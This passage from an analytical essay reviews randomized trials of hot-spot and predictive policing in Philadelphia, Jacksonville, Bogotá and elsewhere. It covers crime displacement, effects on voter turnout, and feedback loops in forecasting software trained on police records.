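- **Awareness.** Officers learned at roll call which cells the program had picked, and gave them extra attention when they had time.
- **Marked car.** Officers got the same briefing, and one marked police car with one or two officers patrolled only the predicted areas.
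- **Unmarked car.** This was the same as the marked-car condition, except that the car was unmarked and its officers often wore plain clothes.
- **Control.** Nobody in the district could open the software, and policing continued as usual.

The first phase, in the summer of 2015, covered property crime from 8 a.m. to 4 p.m. The researchers then repeated the random assignment for a winter phase, which covered violent crime from 6 p.m. to 2 a.m.

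Expected property crime in the target areas was 31% lower with marked cars than under normal policing, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208), and the 95% interval ran from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. The paper labels this p-value two-tailed, but it matches a one-tailed test of the estimate and standard deviation in the same table. The two-tailed value would be about 0.4, so the evidence is weaker than reported. The other two responses showed no benefit. Estimated property crime was 11% higher in awareness districts and 13% higher with unmarked cars, both well within the range of chance.

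Ratcliffe and colleagues warn against relying only on statistical significance, partly because they counted every reported crime instead of taking a sample. But a complete count doesn't show that the cars caused the difference. With only five districts in each condition, chance could easily have put the marked cars in districts that would have had less crime that summer anyway.

The number of crimes was also small. Across the five control districts, the areas that the program would have targeted had 68 reported property crimes during the phase. A 31% reduction would be about 21 crimes, or four per district. Five cars each working 90 eight-hour shifts total 3,600 car-hours, so preventing one crime would take roughly 170 hours of patrol. It would take fewer hours if the effect outlasted the shift. Shifts with a property crime were about 40% less common in the eight hours after the marked cars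 left, a possible diffusion of benefits, but this was not statistically significant either.

The experiment's design also made the forecasts worse. The program had to choose three cells in every district every day, even though the control districts had no property crime during about 40% of the shifts. It couldn't choose more in a district with a lot of crime. It also varied its choices slightly at random, because officers in another city had complained that returning to the same block was boring. In the control districts, the target areas covered about 7% of the land and contained about 14% of the property crime, so they were only about twice as crime-prone as the district average.

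Officers couldn't easily stay within a single block, especially on one-way streets, so the researchers included the surrounding cells in the target areas. The police cars had no location trackers, so researchers rode along instead. In an eight-hour shift, they found only about three and a half hours when at least half of the cars were patrolling the target areas.

A less restricted program would probably have found places with more crime to prevent, which would make an effective response more valuable. The awareness districts came closest in the experiment to a forecast without a defined action, since officers knew where to go but had no set task there and no time set aside. These districts showed no sign of a benefit, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule one out.

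The results for violent crime are harder to interpret, and the published accounts conflict. Violent crime was 56% higher than expected in awareness districts and 24% higher in marked-car districts. Ratcliffe and colleagues do not call the increases significant (p = 0.15 and 0.31) and know of no theory that would explain them. The control districts' target areas had only 24 violent crimes in three months, so a 56% increase from that level would be about 13 incidents.

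CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice website that rates crime programs, nevertheless describes both rises as statistically significant. It contradicts itself on violent crime in the awareness districts, reporting no significant difference from the control districts in one sentence and a significant increase in the next. It also attributes a significant 46% fall in property crime to marked cars, but in the paper that figure is an estimate for the eight hours after the shift. The paper is the better source on its own data, and it doesn't support the claim that telling officers about a forecast increases violence. CrimeSolutions rates the program Ineffective, but "inconclusive" would be more accurate.

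### Problem-solving and saturation patrol in Jacksonville

A 2009 trial in Jacksonville, Florida, compared two more distinct responses. Taylor, Koper and Woods, in *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Different Policing Strategies at Hot Spots*, report that the sheriff's office and a research group identified 83 hot spots of street violence, meaning violence outside the home or family. The hot spots averaged about 13 acres. For 90 days, 22 randomly chosen hot spots received problem-solving, 21 received saturation patrol and the other 40 received normal policing.

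Under saturation patrol, pairs of officers in separate cars covered one to three hot spots at the riskiest times of the week. In the problem-solving places, 60 officers and four crime analysts worked full-time on the causes of the violence. They worked with business owners and rental managers to improve security, enforced building codes, organized residents, cleaned up the area and arranged social services. They also did some ordinary investigation and enforcement.

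In the 90 days after the problem-solving ended, street violence in those places was 33% lower than the trend in the control places would predict, or roughly 31 fewer incidents across the 22 hot spots. The difference was statistically significant. During saturation patrol, street violence fell by up to 20%, but this could have been chance, and violence rebounded afterward.

A lasting effect makes sense if officers changed something about the place, because a new fence or a better-managed building, unlike a patrol, remains after they leave. But the two results are hard to compare, since the 33% figure covers the period after the program and the 20% figure covers the period during it. The trial was also too small to detect moderate effects reliably, so the result for saturation patrol doesn't show that it failed. The researchers calculated that they would have needed about 339 places, four times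 as many as they had, for a good chance of detecting a one-third drop.

The two groups also differed in hours and personnel. Each problem-solving place received about 95 officer-hours a week, compared with 53 for each saturation patrol place, according to CrimeSolutions. Naftel adds that commanders picked the problem-solving officers for their reputation as "change makers" and gave them three days of training, while they chose the saturation officers for their availability and willingness to work overtime. Because the trial compared two combinations of tactics, people and hours, it can't show which part mattered.

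In the areas between 100 and 500 feet from the problem-solving places, calls to the police about violence rose by around 30%, but officially recorded violent incidents didn't rise. Taylor and colleagues suggest that violence may have moved a block or two away, or that residents who had seen the police take an interest may have become more willing to call. It isn't possible to tell from the call records which explanation is right.

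CrimeSolutions rates the Jacksonville program "No Effects." Its reviewers considered all violence, street violence and property crime. Problem-solving had a significant effect only on street violence, and saturation patrol had no significant effect on any of the three. In 2021 the reviewers assessed the two responses separately but kept a single overall rating for the program. Hinkle and colleagues also average across outcomes, and their average for problem-solving in Jacksonville is almost exactly zero.

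These summaries are accurate as averages, but they give the main target no extra weight. The sheriff's office had selected the hot spots for street violence, so that outcome deserves more attention than property crime. But the trial was small, and only one of several outcomes was significant, so the finding needs to be replicated. "Promising but unconfirmed" describes the problem-solving more fairly than either "33% less violence" or "No Effects".

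### What the patrols did to voter turnout

Stops and arrests can do harm that crime counts don't measure. Some political scientists worry that heavy policing leads people to avoid the government altogether, including by not voting. Naftel used the random assignment in Jacksonville to test this, by matching voter records to the hot spots. About 10,000 people living in the hot spots had registered to vote before the trial, and 74% of them were Black.

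Saturation patrol led to many more confrontations. Naftel reports an 85% increase, in one passage for stops and arrests and in another for stops alone. Stops, citations and arrests together rose by about 150% in police dispatch records. There was no clear increase in the problem-solving places.

In the local election of April 2011, two years after the trial, turnout was nevertheless 2.8 percentage points higher in the saturation places and 3.3 points higher in the problem-solving places than in the control places. Turnout in that election was low, at about 30%. The increases in the August 2010 primary were 2.5 and 1.8 points. The estimates for the November 2010 election were also positive but less certain. Turnout didn't differ detectably between the two responses in any of the three elections.

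Naftel thinks the visible police presence reassured people who were worried about crime. The increases came almost entirely from the hot spots with the most crime beforehand, which fits that explanation. Anger at the police could also drive people to vote, but Naftel found no protests, no swing against the sheriff and no surge of young or infrequent voters. Residents also weren't unusually fond of the police. In a 2008 survey, 88% of Black respondents in Jacksonville said that local police treated Black people less fairly than white people, compared with 73% of Black Americans in a 2007 national poll.

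This is good evidence that a 90-day surge of patrols didn't put most registered voters off voting. It is much weaker evidence about the people officers stopped. Naftel notes that they may have lived elsewhere or never registered, and in either case they wouldn't be in the data. In terms of the threshold rule, turnout measures part of the effect on the neighborhood, but much of the harm from a false alarm falls on the person stopped.

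### Tactics matched to places in Philadelphia

The largest effect in any of these trials came from a different tactic, tested in an earlier Philadelphia experiment in 2010 and 2011. *Does What Police Do at Hot Spots Matter?* (Groff, Ratcliffe and colleagues, 2015) describes the experiment, which covered 81 violent places averaging about 28 acres each. The police tried foot patrol, problem-oriented policing and offender-focused policing, in which a team concentrates on particular people it suspects of repeated violence.

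| Tactic | Change in violent crime, compared with its own control places | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Offender-focused policing | −42% | −59% to −19% |
| Foot patrol | −5% | −29% to +28% |
| Problem-oriented policing | +16% | −18% to +63% |

An intelligence analyst helped each offender-focused team keep a list of people with a history of violence who lived in the area or were suspects in crimes there. Officers watched these people, stopped to chat with them and served arrest warrants. Pedestrian and car stops still didn't rise significantly. Groff and colleagues suggest that a list of names lets officers leave other residents alone. That depends on whether the list names the right people, which the trial didn't test.

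Each estimate in the table applies only to the kind of place that police commanders had picked for that tactic, so the table doesn't show that offender-focused policing is the best of the three. Before any random assignment, commanders chose 27 places that they considered suitable for each tactic. Chance then decided which 20 received it and which 7 served as controls. Perhaps commanders chose places for offender-focused policing where a few known people caused most of the violence. Following those people might work there and achieve nothing on a street where strangers fight outside bars. In Jacksonville, by contrast, any of the 83 hot spots could have received either response.

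The sorting resembles how a sensible department would work, since commanders would normally match the tactic to the place. The trial is a fair test of that procedure, but it can't show what would have happened if commanders had matched tactics to places differently.

The problem-oriented policing was also weak. Officers had one day of training and did the work between radio calls, whereas the offender-focused teams were exempt from calls. Their analysis of the problems was shallow. In at least eight of the 20 places, officers switched to nonviolent crime or quality-of-life complaints after looking at recent figures. The researchers measured only violence, so a team that successfully dealt with burglaries would have counted as a failure. Groff and colleagues say this wasn't a strong test of problem-solving.

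Foot patrol officers walked their areas as planned, but they covered only one shift a day, compared with two in an earlier Philadelphia trial that had cut violence by 23%. The patrol areas were also larger than in that trial, and eight of them had patrols only during the day, when there was less crime.

The 42% estimate is also uncertain because it relies on a comparison with seven control places. In simulations, a trial of similar design had only about a 23% chance of detecting a 30% reduction from offender-focused policing. Groff and colleagues regard a significant result under these conditions as a sign of a large effect, but significant results from tests with so little power tend to be exaggerated, because only unusually large estimates reach significance. The true effect could be well below 42% and still be worthwhile.

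### An average over 34 studies

Hinkle and colleagues combined 34 evaluations of problem-oriented policing published between 1989 and 2018, mostly from the United States. They report a 33.8% reduction in crime and disorder relative to comparison places or groups. The results favored problem-oriented policing in 31 of the studies.

The 33.8% appears to be a miscalculation. The average effect was 0.291 on a logarithmic scale where positive numbers favor the police, and the reviewers converted it by taking e^0.291 − 1 = 0.338. For a strong enough program, this method could give a crime reduction of more than 100%. An effect of 0.291 means that the comparison places ended up with 1.338 times as much crime as the treated places, after adjusting for their starting levels, so the reduction in the treated places was 1 − 1/1.338, or about 25%.

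Even 25% is probably too high for a typical program, because the weaker studies had a large influence. Only nine of the 34 were randomized. Of the other 25, ten compared the treated places with the rest of the city or population, which may have been quite different to begin with. The four largest effects, including the one for Enfield's alley gates, came from submissions for a problem-solving award, and a police department is unlikely to enter a project that failed. The reviewers found smaller effects in the randomized trials and after correcting for unpublished results, though both estimates remained positive and significant.

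Two studies without random assignment show why a fall in recorded crime may not be due to the police response. In Glendale, Arizona, police chose convenience stores for a program because they had a lot of crime. Calls there fell by 42%, but calls at similar stores outside the program fell by 31%, and an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a better one whatever the police do. At a Walmart store, recorded thefts under $500 fell by 45% after police stopped responding to them and introduced a new reporting system. The change in reporting may account for much of the fall.

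The average also covers very different actions. Police worked with motel managers, took teenagers on tours of a jail, asked shops to check customers' identification and supervised people on probation. Some projects were mainly enforcement, such as drug crackdowns or a curfew with "zero tolerance" policing. The review therefore supports the four-step process more than any one response, and it doesn't compare help with enforcement. An agency can't assume that whichever response its officers choose will produce a 25% reduction.

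In most of these studies, the treated places received more police attention as well as better analysis, so either could have caused the improvement. A 1995 trial of drug markets in Jersey City, New Jersey, is more informative because it assigned similar numbers of detectives to both groups. Detectives in one group made arrests as opportunities arose. Those in the other analyzed each place, planned a crackdown to suit it, worked with landlords and city regulators, and then kept watch. Disorder calls rose significantly less with the planned approach, but it had no effect on calls about violence or property crime.

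In a trial in Lowell, Massachusetts, police combined social services, arrests for minor offenses and changes to the physical surroundings. According to Groff and colleagues, the physical changes were associated with the largest fall in calls to the police, followed by the arrests. This only hints at which actions help, because police used all three to varying degrees in every treated place, and the mix in each place wasn't assigned at random.

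### A later trial in two cities

The trial by Taylor, Liu and colleagues covered 102 hot spots in two mid-sized cities on the US East Coast, 42 in City A and 60 in City B. In 2019 and 2020, half of the hot spots in each city received problem-oriented policing with extra community involvement for 16 or 17 months, far longer than the 90 days in Jacksonville.

The program had no overall effect on property or violent crime in either city while it was running. The places received too little problem-solving to conclude that it doesn't work. Officers had half a day of training and fitted the work around their normal patrols. They spent just under seven hours a month at each treated hot spot in City A and a little over three in City B, and much of that time went to ordinary patrol and enforcement. By comparison, the problem-solving places in Jacksonville had received around 400 officer-hours a month.

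The pandemic made things worse, particularly in City A, where the police made their biggest effort in the spring and summer of 2020, while under instructions to avoid contact with the public. It explains less in City B, where officers had done most of their work in 2019 and the main problem was staff shortages.

In the last four months of 2020, after the program in City B had ended, violent crime was about 2.6 times as high in the treated places as in the control places, in a model that adjusted for other differences. The increase was clear only in the places that had received the least attention, where violence was more than three times as high. Taylor, Liu and colleagues think this may reflect how officers spent their time, since they had neglected the places that started with less crime. That can explain why the low-attention places differed from the rest, but not why the treated places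 as a whole did worse than the control places, because places were assigned to the two groups at random. The raw averages were only 0.6 and 0.3 violent crimes per place every two months, so a few incidents could have produced the gap. The researchers recommend a replication before anyone concludes that the program increased violence.

### Which responses had their own officers

The four trials had nine treated groups in total. They differed in whether officers had time reserved for the work or had to fit it around their usual duties.

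| Response | Trial | Reserved time? | Estimated effect | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offender-focused policing | Philadelphia, 2010–11 | Yes | Violent crime −42% | Yes |
| Problem-solving | Jacksonville, 2009 | Yes | Street violence −33%, afterward | Yes |
| Marked car | Philadelphia, 2015 | Yes | Property crime −31% | No |
| Saturation patrol | Jacksonville, 2009 | Yes | Violence down by up to 20% | No |
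| Foot patrol | Philadelphia, 2010–11 | Yes | Violent crime −5% | No |
| Unmarked car | Philadelphia, 2015 | Yes | Property crime +13% | No |
| Roll-call awareness | Philadelphia, 2015 | No | Property crime +11% | No |
| Problem-solving | Philadelphia, 2010–11 | No | Violent crime +16% | No |
| Problem-solving with community involvement | Cities A and B, 2019–20 | No | No overall reduction | No |

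Both significant reductions came from teams with time reserved for the job, and none of the responses that officers had to fit around other work showed a benefit. Reserved time clearly wasn't enough by itself, since the unmarked cars and foot patrols also had it. The pattern is only suggestive, because the trials didn't randomly assign reserved time and differed in many other ways. It is still a practical warning for a department that buys forecasting software and plans to mention the forecasts at roll call without reserving time for officers to act on them.

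The best-supported conclusion is that extra police attention at hot spots usually reduces crime there. Taylor, Liu and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 62 evaluations, most of which found significant reductions, and CrimeSolutions rates hot spots policing as a whole as Effective against overall crime. Reasonable evidence also suggests that looking for causes helps on average, though by less than the headline figure. The trials don't establish which response is best. The Jacksonville trial is the strongest reason to prefer problem-solving to saturation patrol, but it is a single small trial, and its problem-solving teams also had more hours and handpicked officers.

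A department would also need to know how much each response harms the people it affects, but the trials provide very little evidence on this. Hinkle and colleagues found that few studies measured anything besides crime, and that those that did showed little change in residents' fear of crime or view of the police. None of the four trials followed the people whom officers stopped, questioned or put on a list to find out what happened to them. A department can therefore get rough estimates of b, the benefit of acting, for several responses, but almost no estimates of c, the harm from acting on a false alarm.

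## Whether prevented crime moves elsewhere

The benefit b also depends on what happens outside the hot spot. A patrol can clear thieves from one corner, but the city gains nothing if they steal just as much at the next corner instead. A trial that counts crime only at the patrolled places would record this as a success.

In an interview with Méndez Beck in *Priority Theme Spotlight*, the economist Santiago Tobón explained how easily researchers could miss crime that moves elsewhere. In his example, a city has 100 hot spots with ten crimes each. Police treat half of them and crime there disappears, so they seem to have prevented 500 crimes. But the ten crimes from each treated hot spot spread evenly across its 20 neighboring streets. Each of the 1,000 neighboring streets gains half a crime, which hardly anyone would notice, but together they gain 500, so the city has as much crime as before.

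### Reasons to expect either result

Criminologists say crime has been displaced when preventing it in one place or form leads to crime in another. A burglar might move to another street, come back after a patrol has left, choose houses without alley gates, break a window instead of forcing a door, or steal from cars instead of homes. When police arrest a drug dealer, someone else may start selling in the same place. Some displacement is still an improvement, for example if burglars turn to shoplifting.

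The economic argument for displacement is that offenders weigh the gains from a crime against the risk of arrest, so extra police on one street make other streets more attractive. Some theories go further and treat the amount of crime as fixed by the number of people disposed to commit it. The criminologist Nick Tilley counters that removing every lock and alarm would surely increase crime, so adding them must be able to reduce it.

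Many opportunities are also tied to a place. A pickpocket at a busy station won't find the same crowd on a side street, and a burglar faces more risk in an unfamiliar neighborhood. When Bennett and Wright interviewed burglars for a 1984 study, only 43% said they would look for another target if something stopped them. Some took it as bad luck and gave up for the day. A drunken fight that a passing patrol prevents may never happen.

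Crime can also fall in places where the police did nothing, which is called diffusion of benefits. In 1994, Clarke and Weisburd described two ways this could happen. Offenders rarely know where a patrol area ends, so they may avoid the surrounding streets too. They may also decide that a target farther away isn't worth the effort. Displacement and diffusion can happen together, for example if burglars avoid the whole district while car thieves move a few blocks.

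### Measuring crime nearby

To detect either effect, researchers compare crime in the target area where police act, a surrounding buffer where displaced crime would probably go, and a control area far enough away to be unaffected. The control area shows how crime would have changed anyway.

Bowers and Johnson combined the three in 2003 in a measure called the weighted displacement quotient. Let A, B and C be the number of crimes in the target, buffer and control areas, with 0 for the period before the action and 1 for the period during or after it. Then

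quotient = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀).

The numerator is the change in the buffer-to-control ratio, and the denominator is the change in the target-to-control ratio.

| Area | Crimes before | Crimes after | Expected after, given the control trend | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target (A) | 100 | 60 | 90 | −30 |
| Buffer (B) | 200 | 198 | 180 | +18 |
| Control (C) | 1,000 | 900 | 900 | 0 |

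The buffer's ratio rises from 0.20 to 0.22, and the target's falls from 0.10 to about 0.067. The quotient is 0.02 / −0.033, or −0.6. Multiplying the top and bottom by C₁ gives the +18 and −30 in the last column. For every ten crimes prevented in the target, six more than expected occurred in the buffer, so the net reduction was 12 crimes instead of 30. Without the control area, an evaluator would have seen crime fall slightly in the buffer and concluded that none had moved there.

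A positive quotient indicates diffusion. A quotient between 0 and −1 indicates partial displacement, and one below −1 means the buffer gained more crime than the target lost. The quotient is useful only if crime in the target fell relative to the control area, because otherwise there was nothing to displace.

Whether a study finds that crime moved depends partly on the size of the buffer, the surrounding area where researchers look for displaced crime. A narrow buffer misses crimes by offenders who travel farther, but widening it makes a few extra crimes hard to detect among hundreds of others. The finding also depends on which records the study uses. In the Jacksonville trial, nearby calls about violence rose but recorded incidents didn't.

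Chance is a bigger problem. If the crimes in the example are independent events, the buffer's rise of 18 has a standard error of about 20, so it could easily be random variation. The target's drop of 30 has a standard error of only about 13. An evaluator would probably report a significant reduction and no significant displacement, even if 60% of the prevented crime really had moved.

### What the reviews found

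Most reviews have found diffusion at least as common as displacement. The largest review of hot spots policing, *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019), covers 65 studies containing 78 tests. In the studies that measured crime nearby, the average result favored diffusion.

In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of situational prevention, such as better locks and lighting. They found signs of displacement in 26% of the tests that looked for it and signs of diffusion in 27%. These are percentages of tests, so they don't show how much crime moved. Very few of the evaluations checked whether crime had moved to another time of day. The Philadelphia experiment did check, and it found a possible fall in property crime in the shift after the marked cars left.

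A 2011 review by Bowers and colleagues combined results from 16 studies of policing focused on particular areas. Judging by the average odds ratio of 1.39, crime in the treated areas was about 28% lower than the comparison areas would predict. Nearby areas showed a small diffusion of benefits, but it was not statistically significant. In 2014, Telep and colleagues studied larger areas, such as neighborhoods and whole cities. They found no significant displacement or diffusion in the 20 studies with usable figures, none of which was randomized.

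Abt, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Crime, place, policy, and politics*, surveyed 17 systematic reviews, including most of these, and concluded that place-based programs "do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas". The reviews' agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests, because several include the same trials. Abt and colleagues focused mainly on violence in public places and left out reviews that dealt only with nonviolent crime, which is an important gap because property crime may be more likely to move.

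### A study designed to find displacement

Most evaluations look for displacement as an afterthought, using whatever records exist for the surrounding streets. Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues (2026), in *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?*, a new edition of work first published in 2006, describe a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, that was designed to look for it. They chose two areas with a lot of street crime, one known for drug dealing and the other for prostitution, and two neighboring areas to which offenders could easily move. Police acted intensively in the target areas and left the neighboring ones alone.

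Observers made more than 6,000 visits of 20 minutes each to the target and neighboring areas and recorded what they saw on the street. This meant the researchers didn't have to rely on police records, which can change just because officers are paying more attention. Other researchers interviewed people and spent time in the areas. They found that crime didn't simply move to the neighboring areas, which were more likely to improve. Offenders gave practical reasons for staying put, including the danger of working in a place that other offenders controlled.

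This is good evidence that even people who make a living from crime don't always move. But there were only two target areas, and both were markets, where sellers need customers to know where to find them. The result may not apply to burglars, who have no regular customers to lose by moving.

### Doubled patrols in Bogotá

The main evidence on the other side comes from Bogotá, Colombia. In 2016 a new mayor sent more police and city services to high-crime streets, and agreed to choose those streets at random. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), a draft of the study, covers 1,919 street segments picked by the city and the police, each running from one intersection to the next. Of these, 681 received only extra patrols, 126 only extra city services, 75 both and 1,037 neither.

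For eight months, officers spent about 169 minutes a day on each street chosen for extra patrols, compared with 92 on each of the other streets in the trial. The city hired no more police, so the extra time came from other streets. Each patrol area had about 130 streets and at most two got extra patrols, so each of the rest lost only about a minute a day. Contractors also repaired the lights on 41 of the 47 streets that needed it and cleaned up 74 of the 123 that needed cleaning, but residents barely noticed.

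Blattman and colleagues also tracked reported crime on 77,848 other streets within 250 meters of the streets in the trial, and compared those close to a treated street with those farther away. High-crime streets cluster in the city center, where almost any random draw would put a street near a treated one, so their higher crime could look like displacement. To correct for this, the researchers weighted each street by how likely it was to end up in its group. They also simulated the random draw thousands of times to see how large a difference chance alone would produce. Without these corrections, they would have found much larger and highly significant displacement.

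| Streets | Change in crimes per street | Number of streets | Change in total crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra patrols | −0.098 | 756 | −74 |
| Extra services | −0.133 | 201 | −27 |
| Near extra patrols | +0.017 | 52,095 | +872 |
| Near extra services | +0.002 | 21,286 | +42 |
| Net change | | | +813 |

(The 75 streets with both treatments count in each of the first two rows.)

None of the four estimates is statistically significant. The net increase of 813 is about 2% of the city's reported crime, with a 95% interval from −914 to +1,926. Property crime rose by an estimated 990, with an interval from −316 to +1,941, and violent crime fell by an estimated 177, with an interval from −894 to +347.

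The abstract of the published article, *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021), keeps the main conclusion that the effects on the treated streets were modest and that crime, especially property crime, was displaced nearby. It doesn't give the +990 or the −177, so these are best treated as draft estimates. It also leaves out the 2019 draft abstract's claim that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city. An earlier version from 2017 called the effect on violent crime "ambiguous", which is still the best description.

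The displacement estimate is also implausibly large, which the intervals don't show. The treated streets lost about 101 crimes and the nearby streets gained about 914, so the quotient would be about −9. Crimes that simply moved can't outnumber the crimes that disappeared. An offender pushed toward poorer targets might commit more thefts to make the same money, but hardly nine times as many. More likely, much of the increase is a small chance difference per street, multiplied across tens of thousands of streets. If every crime the patrols prevented had moved nearby, each nearby street would have gained about 0.0014 crimes, a twelfth of the estimate in the table.

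Blattman and colleagues are more confident about the total, and their published article rules out a fall of more than 2% in the city's crime. Judging by the averages in the draft, the treated streets started with only about 2% of the city's crime, so even eliminating all of it would barely have exceeded that limit. The result is still evidence against a large diffusion of benefits, which could have reduced crime on thousands of other streets.

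### The streets that got both

On the 75 streets with both extra patrols and extra services, the 2019 draft reports a 57% fall in crime, which was highly significant. This suggests that police and services work better together, but Blattman and colleagues advise caution. The combination was not their main analysis, and the fall amounts to only about 32 crimes. By chance, these streets also had more crime than the others beforehand, and the result is not significant without a statistical adjustment for such differences.

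The percentage is uncertain because CEBCP's *Micro Places*, a summary of the 2021 article, gives it as 45.6%, while the Inter-American Development Bank's *Hot Spot Policing and Municipal Services Intervention (Bogotá)* attributes that figure to a separate 2018 report on the trial.

Blattman and colleagues also estimated that if all 882 treated streets had received both interventions, there would have been 373 fewer crimes on those streets but a net increase of 664 across the city. This estimate has the same weakness as the main total, because it multiplies small, uncertain effects by a very large number of streets. But it shows that a large fall in crime on the treated streets wouldn't by itself mean less crime overall.

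### Lasting motives and crimes of passion

Blattman and colleagues explain their results by offenders' motives. Someone who steals for money still wants money after a patrol appears, so they go elsewhere. A fight outside a bar is different because the anger may have passed by the time the patrol leaves. According to the mayor's office, fights led to 81% of Bogotá's homicides in 2015.

The totals fit this explanation, since property crime rose and violent crime fell. The gap between the two is suggestive but not significant by the usual standard (p = 0.071). The details fit less well. The extra patrols reduced violent crime on the treated streets by about a quarter, or 50 crimes. But the draft's estimated increase of 0.001 violent crimes per nearby street adds up to about 50 across 52,095 streets, though rounding makes this total very approximate. The patrols may therefore not have reduced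 violence overall.

Most of the estimated fall in violent crime comes instead from streets near those with extra city services. These nearby streets had about 190 fewer violent crimes. Residents barely noticed the services on their own street, so the services seem unlikely to have calmed fights on the next one. This effect also disappears when the researchers model distance in other ways. The Bogotá data therefore provide little support for the idea that patrols prevent crimes of passion without moving them.

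Evidence from other places is mixed. Blattman and colleagues cite a study of Mexico in which drug trafficking moved to neighboring municipalities after a crackdown, and an experiment in India in which drunk drivers took other roads to avoid police checkpoints. Both fit the theory, because traffickers and drivers on their way home have a lasting motive. But the drug dealers and prostitutes in Jersey City also had one, and they mostly didn't move.

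Medellín, Colombia, is another exception. Collazos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Hot spots policing in a high-crime environment*, randomly assigned 384 of 967 hot spots to six months of extra patrols. Car thefts fell, and there was no sign that they had moved. They also fell in nearby hot spots, and the researchers estimate a reduction of about 11% across the city. The patrols had no direct effect on other crimes. The researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, and they acknowledge that common corrections would make most of the results non-significant, so the fall in car theft is promising but uncertain.

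To reconcile the two Colombian trials, Tobón, who worked on both, argues in *Placed-based interventions, police trust and crime* that whether crime moves depends not only on motive but also on whether the gains from crime are concentrated in a few places.

| Type of crime | Expected result of extra patrols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No lasting motive | Falls without moving | Homicide in Bogotá |
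| Lasting motive, gains concentrated in a few places | Falls without moving | Car theft in Medellín |
| Lasting motive, gains available in many places | Moves around the corner | Property crime in Bogotá |

The second condition makes sense, because a thief who loses one of the few good places to steal cars may have nowhere comparable to go, whereas phones are worth stealing on almost any busy street. It would also explain Jersey City, if the established markets were the only places with enough customers. But Tobón added it after seeing the results, and a theory with two adjustable conditions can explain almost any pair of cities. To test it properly, researchers would need to measure how concentrated the gains are before a trial begins, predict which crimes will move, and then check whether they do.

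### What small studies can miss

Blattman and colleagues think criminologists have been too quick to accept that benefits usually spread to nearby areas. The typical hot spots study has fewer than 30 treated places, and many look for displacement only within one or two blocks. Some check after the extra policing has ended, when offenders may have returned. Such studies could easily miss a small increase in crime on each of many streets.

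Blattman and colleagues also doubt that the earlier results are as precise as they appear. In a 2014 version of the review by Braga and colleagues, eight of the 13 estimates for nearby areas had p-values below 0.001, a level the much larger Bogotá trial never reached. Blattman's team suspects that many studies overstated their precision by treating neighboring places as if they were independent.

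The small size of the studies is a strong reason to doubt the precision of the reviews, but it doesn't explain why they lean toward diffusion. Random errors in small studies go in both directions, so averaging many studies cancels much of the error. For displacement to be the norm, something would have to bias the results toward diffusion. Narrow buffers could do this if fear of patrols deters crime on the nearest streets while offenders move farther away. Studies that found displacement may also have been less likely to be published. Both are plausible, but nobody has shown that either effect is large enough to reverse the average. By Blattman and colleagues' own count, six of the nine better hot spots studies with more than 15 control places reported diffusion and three reported displacement.

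The objection also applies to the Bogotá trial. If every prevented crime had moved to nearby streets, those streets would have averaged only 0.0014 extra crimes each, too few for the trial to detect even with tens of thousands of streets. The trial's results are consistent with no spillover, and just barely with the average diffusion found in earlier studies.

Full displacement therefore looks unlikely as a general rule, particularly for street markets and for crimes that depend on a specific place. Partial displacement is much harder to exclude, especially for theft. The evidence is also too weak for a police department to count on extra benefits from diffusion when deciding whether a program is worthwhile.

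### Choosing an action when crime may move

An agency should compare responses by the net number of crimes they prevent. If the program in the invented example cost $30,000, it cost $2,500 per crime prevented after subtracting the 18 extra crimes in the buffer, compared with $1,000 when counting only the target. A response with the same total cost that prevented only 20 crimes in the target but displaced none would be better value, at $1,500 per crime.

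The kind of crime matters as well as the number. At face value, the Bogotá draft's estimates imply that the city had 177 fewer violent crimes and 990 more property crimes, or about 5.6 more property crimes for each violent crime prevented. Many people would accept that trade if the violent crimes were serious assaults, as Blattman and colleagues suggest a mayor reasonably might. But the estimates are so uncertain that the real trade could have been much better or worse. The victims would also be different people, including residents of streets that had been fairly safe.

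A forecast can rank streets by expected crime, but it doesn't show where offenders will go when police arrive. That depends partly on what the police do. Extra patrols in Bogotá did not increase arrests or drug seizures, so the people they deterred were still free to offend elsewhere. Blattman and colleagues suggest testing patrols that cover clusters of neighboring streets, to protect the next corner too, or that change location from month to month, to make them harder to avoid. More arrests might also limit displacement, but they would increase the harm to anyone police stop by mistake.

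Changing the place is another option, and it can protect people without police contact, as the alley gates in Enfield seem to have done. A burglar can still go to a street without gates, so a department should check for displacement there as well. It should choose the buffer before the program starts and report the combined change in the target and buffer with its margin of error.

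## Actions that alter the data a model learns from

An alley gate and a patrol may prevent the same burglary, but only the patrol adds to the crime records. Officers on patrol find drugs in a stopped car or see a fight, and they write reports about offenses that nobody else would have recorded. If a department trains its forecasts on those reports, the action it chooses today affects where the forecasts lead it to send officers next month.

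Suppose a model forecasts more crime in district A than in district B, and the police department sends more officers to A. They record the offenses they see there, while similar offenses in B go unrecorded. The new records go into the training data and raise the next forecast for A, even if crime hasn't changed in either district. *FairSense* (2025) points out that a brief rise in crime or one bad forecast can start this feedback loop.

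Better street lighting mostly avoids the problem because lights don't produce crime reports themselves. Residents may still notice and report more crime under brighter light, which would have some effect on the records.

### A simulation of drug policing in Oakland

*Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes a 2016 study in which Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated the loop with police records of drug crime from Oakland, California. They used the published algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, which assumes that each crime raises the risk of more, somewhat as an earthquake raises the risk of aftershocks. They chose drug crime because a national health survey let them estimate drug use without relying on the police. Estimated use was spread across the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in a few mostly non-white, low-income neighborhoods. Given these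 records, the algorithm would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents.

Lum and Isaac then assumed that officers would discover about 20% more crime in the places they were sent to. When these discoveries went back into the data, the algorithm's forecasts for the targeted places rose further above those for the rest of the city.

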